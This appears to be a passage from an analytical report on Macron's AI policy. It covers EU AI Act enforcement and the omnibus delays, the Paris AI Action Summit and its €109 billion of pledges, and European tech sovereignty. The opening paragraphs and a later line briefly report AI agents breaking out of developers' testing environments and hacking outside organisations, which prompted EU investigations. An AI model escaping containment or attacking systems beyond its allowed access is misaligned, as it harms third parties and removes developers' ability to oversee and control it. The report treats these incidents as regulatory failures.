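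The Act soon faced its first test, and by October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, according to Reuters.

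These incidents count against the idea that governments need only regulate uses. The agents caused damage while their developers were still testing them, not because a customer had put them to a harmful use. The European Commission lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. But if the research exemption applies, the law has a gap at the testing stage, and Macron's warning about outdated assumptions will look better than it did in 2023.

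Meanwhile, the EU has postponed much of the rest of the law. In July 2026 it adopted a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. They took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the law firm behind White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
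|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
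| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2023, France accepted rules for uses of AI but wanted codes of conduct instead of rules for models. The outcome is nearly the reverse, since the rules for models are in force and many of the rules for uses will not apply for another year or more.

The omnibus gives some support to Macron's complaint about rigidity. Its preamble describes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The amendments narrow the definition of a safety component and extend concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, so that a growing company does not lose them all at once. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the burden to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which left companies facing a deadline without knowing how to prove they had met the requirements.

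European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline to deliver the standards for high-risk systems, then a second one in August. They published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. Regulating too slowly therefore turned out to be a better diagnosis than regulating too early. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) takes a view closer to Macron's later one, arguing that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. If that is right, the same complaints will return in late 2027.

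It is harder to judge whether regulation held back investment. Europe was already far behind when Macron spoke in June 2023, over two years before any duty for model builders applied, so the AI Act cannot have caused that gap. Mistral has since grown rapidly with the law in place. Uncertainty about future rules may still have discouraged investors from backing companies that then never started, but no available figures isolate that effect.

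Macron's hope for international rules has fared worst, and Europe would probably still be waiting if it had waited to act with the United States. In January 2025, thirteen months after the Toulouse speech, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty, which was the closest thing the United States had to the EU's rules for powerful models.

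## From these speeches to the Paris summit of February 2025

Macron's best chance of securing international rules on AI was the AI Action Summit, which he and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It ended with a declaration that neither the United States nor Britain signed. Macron made much more progress on investment, the other half of his programme.

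### How France came to host

The AI summits began in November 2023 with the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which concentrated on the most powerful models. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that such models could do catastrophic harm. The hosts also announced that South Korea would help run a smaller meeting within about six months and that France would hold the next full summit. France therefore had the role well before the Élysée speech of May 2024. VivaTech 2023 took place before the announcement, but no known evidence connects it with the choice of France.

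Britain and South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the title for the Seoul meeting and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Macron joined that meeting by video from the Élysée on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised there that before the French summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks. France went further by naming its meeting the "AI Action Summit", and organised the work around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

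According to Fortune (2025), the Paris summit was also larger than the small meeting at Bletchley, drawing hundreds of founders and executives and more than 40 heads of state and government.

### €109 billion of pledges

Macron closed the first day with a speech at the Grand Palais, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment, foreign and French, in data centres, computing and partnerships with French companies. The figure is the total that companies and funds, not the state, said they would invest over several years, though RFI, a French public broadcaster, called it an investment plan that Macron had unveiled.

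The United Arab Emirates made the largest pledge, €30 billion to €50 billion, mainly for a data-centre campus of up to a gigawatt. Harici's *France unveils €109 billion artificial intelligence plan* reported that the Élysée announced it on the Friday before the summit. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, promised €20 billion, and the cloud company Fluidstack promised €10 billion for a supercomputer. Bpifrance promised €10 billion and Amazon €6 billion. The €109 billion total is oddly precise, given that the Emirati pledge could vary by €20 billion. Calling the investment "private" is also loose, since the Emirati investors are state-backed and Bpifrance is a public bank.

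Macron said the sum was "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, given the relative size of the two countries. He presumably meant Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. The two are similar per head, but Stargate was only one project, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to invest over $300 billion in 2025 alone.

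An official figure for how much investors had built by late 2026 is hard to find, but the timetables suggest that it was a small part of the total. In May 2025 the partners in the Emirati campus, the largest project, planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open in 2028. By then they included Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia. On that schedule, the campus would still be under construction in late 2026.

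Pledges have grown faster than construction. In 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank promised up to €75 billion for five gigawatts of data centres in France, with a first phase of about €45 billion in the north, CCStartup reports. This was the main announcement at that year's Choose France, Macron's annual gathering for foreign investors. Companies pledged €93 billion there for 71 projects, and the government counted over 15,600 jobs. That is about €6 million per job, so the projects have to be justified more by computing power and tax revenue than by employment.

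Macron's main argument to investors in Paris was France's surplus of electricity. He said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, that officials had identified 35 sites for data centres, and that companies could "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". That surplus is equivalent to about 10 gigawatts of continuous supply. SoftBank's data centres would use about half of it at full power, and a second project of the same size would use nearly all the rest.

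The 2027 presidential election is another risk. Macron cannot stand again, and Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* notes that investors are unsure what the right-wing National Rally would do in power, although the party has supported faster permits for data centres.

On the summit's second day, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a European plan to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative were to provide about €150 billion. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Sixteen months later, a member of the Commission said at VivaTech, in a speech available on Dailymotion, that the EU was setting up 19 smaller "AI factories" and would launch its first call for gigafactories "very soon".

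### Simpler rules and the Notre-Dame approach

"We will simplify," Macron promised in the same speech. Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* took this to mean that France and the EU would reduce their oversight of AI, and quoted him as saying that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". In the transcript, he continues the sentence and applies the point to authorisations, clinical trials and "all the different sectors". He did not mention the AI Act, and he left "smart regulation" for the heads of government to discuss the next day. His complaint in this speech was that "we are most of the time too slow".

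Macron said France would now treat data centres and market authorisations for AI the way it had treated the rebuilding of Notre-Dame: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver." The cathedral had burned in April 2019 and reopened in December 2024, after parliament relaxed planning rules for the site and put a single public body in charge.

The comparison with Notre-Dame makes the plan look better than it is. The cathedral was one building, which the state already owned, and donors had given more than enough money to repair it. The data centres are dozens of private projects that need grid connections and the consent of people who live nearby. The government can speed up permits, but it can't make investors build. The idea wasn't entirely new either, since a bill from April 2024 had already proposed faster procedures for the largest data centres.

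Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, was more cautious than Macron. She wanted to "find the balance" between encouraging innovation and reducing the most serious risks, Silicon UK reported. That week the Commission nevertheless dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Nine months later, in November 2025, it proposed the amendments that would delay much of the AI Act. Macron's speech may have contributed to them, but businesses and other governments were asking for the same thing.

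### The declaration and the two refusals

About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the EU, signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. They agreed on broad priorities such as widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration, protecting workers and limiting AI's environmental impact. The statement created no binding rules and no body to write them, so it fell far short of the global regulation Macron had called for at the Élysée in 2024.

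The American government gave no detailed reason for refusing to sign, but Vice President JD Vance set out its general position in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to the burden of EU digital rules on American companies. He also cautioned governments against working with authoritarian states on AI, evidently with China in mind. Vance did welcome the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the summit, and Macron's promise to simplify the rules may have pleased Washington.

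Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. Many people suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with the United States, but the government denied this. The government's stated reason is at least plausible, because the declaration has very little on security, and three days after the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

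### Whether the summit pushed safety aside

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems might match a country of geniuses as early as 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly on security risks, economic disruption and the question of which states would control the technology. Yoshua Bengio made a similar criticism. He had led an international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned by governments at Bletchley and published less than two weeks before the summit. He said the evidence pointed to major risks soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously.

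The organisers, led by Macron's special envoy Anne Bouverot, replied that they had widened the agenda without abandoning safety. They said safety was part of the summit's work on trust, and France had just set up its own institute for evaluating AI. They also wanted to involve countries that have no leading laboratories and care more about access, jobs and energy. This argument has some merit, because a summit about the risks of a few American models gives most governments little to do, and Paris attracted far more governments than Bletchley had. The organisers also included critical voices. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, warned in the opening remarks that technology had been "tearing us apart" for much of the past decade.

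But the critics were right about the results. The declaration praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary promises without adding to them. Several of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, had not published the safety plans due by the Paris meeting, and the governments announced no consequences. Since then, AI agents have broken out of their developers' tests and hacked other organisations, the kind of problem the Bletchley meeting was meant to prevent.

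### Which links to the earlier speeches are documented

At the Grand Palais in 2025, Macron repeated the target he had given at the Élysée in 2024 of training 100,000 people a year in AI. He had also told CNBC that he expected to raise copyright at the summit, and in Paris he promised to keep defending authors' rights. The summit declaration, however, mentions intellectual property only in a list of subjects for global reflection.

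Some of the same people and companies also featured in the summit. Before Macron put Bouverot in charge of it, she and Philippe Aghion had co-chaired the commission that wrote the March 2024 report. Mistral, whose chief executive had asked for European champions at VivaTech in 2023, signed an agreement with Stellantis, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars. Macron mentioned the agreement on stage as an example of the cooperation he wanted between large companies and French AI firms.

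Other similarities are weaker evidence of a link between the speeches and the summit. The summit launched Current AI, a partnership of governments and companies that began with $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion in five years. It funds open data and open-source tools, much like the "digital commons" programme of 2023, but there is no sign that it grew out of that programme. The summit's emphasis on foreign investors probably owes more to Choose France than to either speech. Macron described the summit as "the collective 'Choose for AI'". His complaint in Paris about slow procedures resembles what he said about regulation at VivaTech in 2023, but it was mostly about obtaining permits, whereas the earlier remarks were about writing a law.

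### From "buy European" to European preference

In the Grand Palais speech Macron also urged European companies to "buy European". He told his American and Asian guests that he had nothing against their products, and that buyers in the United States, China and India also favour good domestic products. In 2024 he had wanted Mistral to stay independent but had proposed no policy to keep it independent. Preferential buying could help do that, and he has pressed for it more strongly since.

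His appearance at VivaTech on 11 June 2025 showed how difficult independence would be. He shared the stage with Mensch and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Mistral planned to build data centres in France with Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. The American Bazaar reported that Macron called the partnership a "game changer" that would strengthen French sovereignty. The partnership gave European customers an alternative to American cloud companies, but Mistral still needed American chips, which Washington can restrict.

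That November he told a summit in Berlin that Europe refused to be a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies and needed a stronger "European preference", according to AFP's report in Daily Sabah (2025). A week later, at the Adopt AI conference in Paris, he said "We have to stop being naïve", as Science|Business reported. At India's AI summit in February 2026, he said that France and India had both chosen strategic autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*.

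In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for non-American users. The following week Macron hosted the G7 summit in Évian. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he met Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman there and planned to push for European access through "trusted partners". The order was the best evidence yet for Macron's warnings about dependence, and his response showed that Europe had no equivalent models to switch to.

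He visited VivaTech on 18 June, for the last time as president, and toured the halls with Modi but did not speak on stage, Maddyness reports. He gave his speech for the fair's tenth anniversary the next evening, at a reception in the Élysée. He called for a "European preference" and asked his audience not to let anyone dismantle ten years of work in the coming budget and presidential debates. He also appealed for support for open-source software, according to *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026).

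On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the Tech Creators Summit at the Élysée. Eight companies, including Mistral, Airbus, Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, agreed to work together on European projects in computing, chips and industrial AI. "We are convinced that we can win this race," Macron said, as quoted in *Intelligence artificielle* (Yehaiten, 2026). The Élysée estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output between 2030 and 2035. Separately, about 80 companies presented some 30 projects worth just over €3 billion.

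Seven countries and the Commission also launched a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners promised €800 million of seed money over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That equals about 11,400 AI chips running continuously, which is useful for research but far less than the leading American companies use. The laboratory is described as "sovereign", but one of its founding partners is AMD, an American chip company.

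Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's AI envoy, had written in a report that Europe had 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap. According to Stenlund (2026), in *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*, Snabe counted 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. At Adopt AI on 3 December, Macron again asked for more public and private investment so that Europeans would not become mere consumers of American or Chinese products.

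He also warned companies against using language models to replace junior staff: "In 10 years you will need this person as your partner." In May 2024 he had argued that the danger to jobs came from adopting AI too late. He still wanted faster adoption, but he now saw that companies could also destroy jobs and their own future expertise by how they adopted it.
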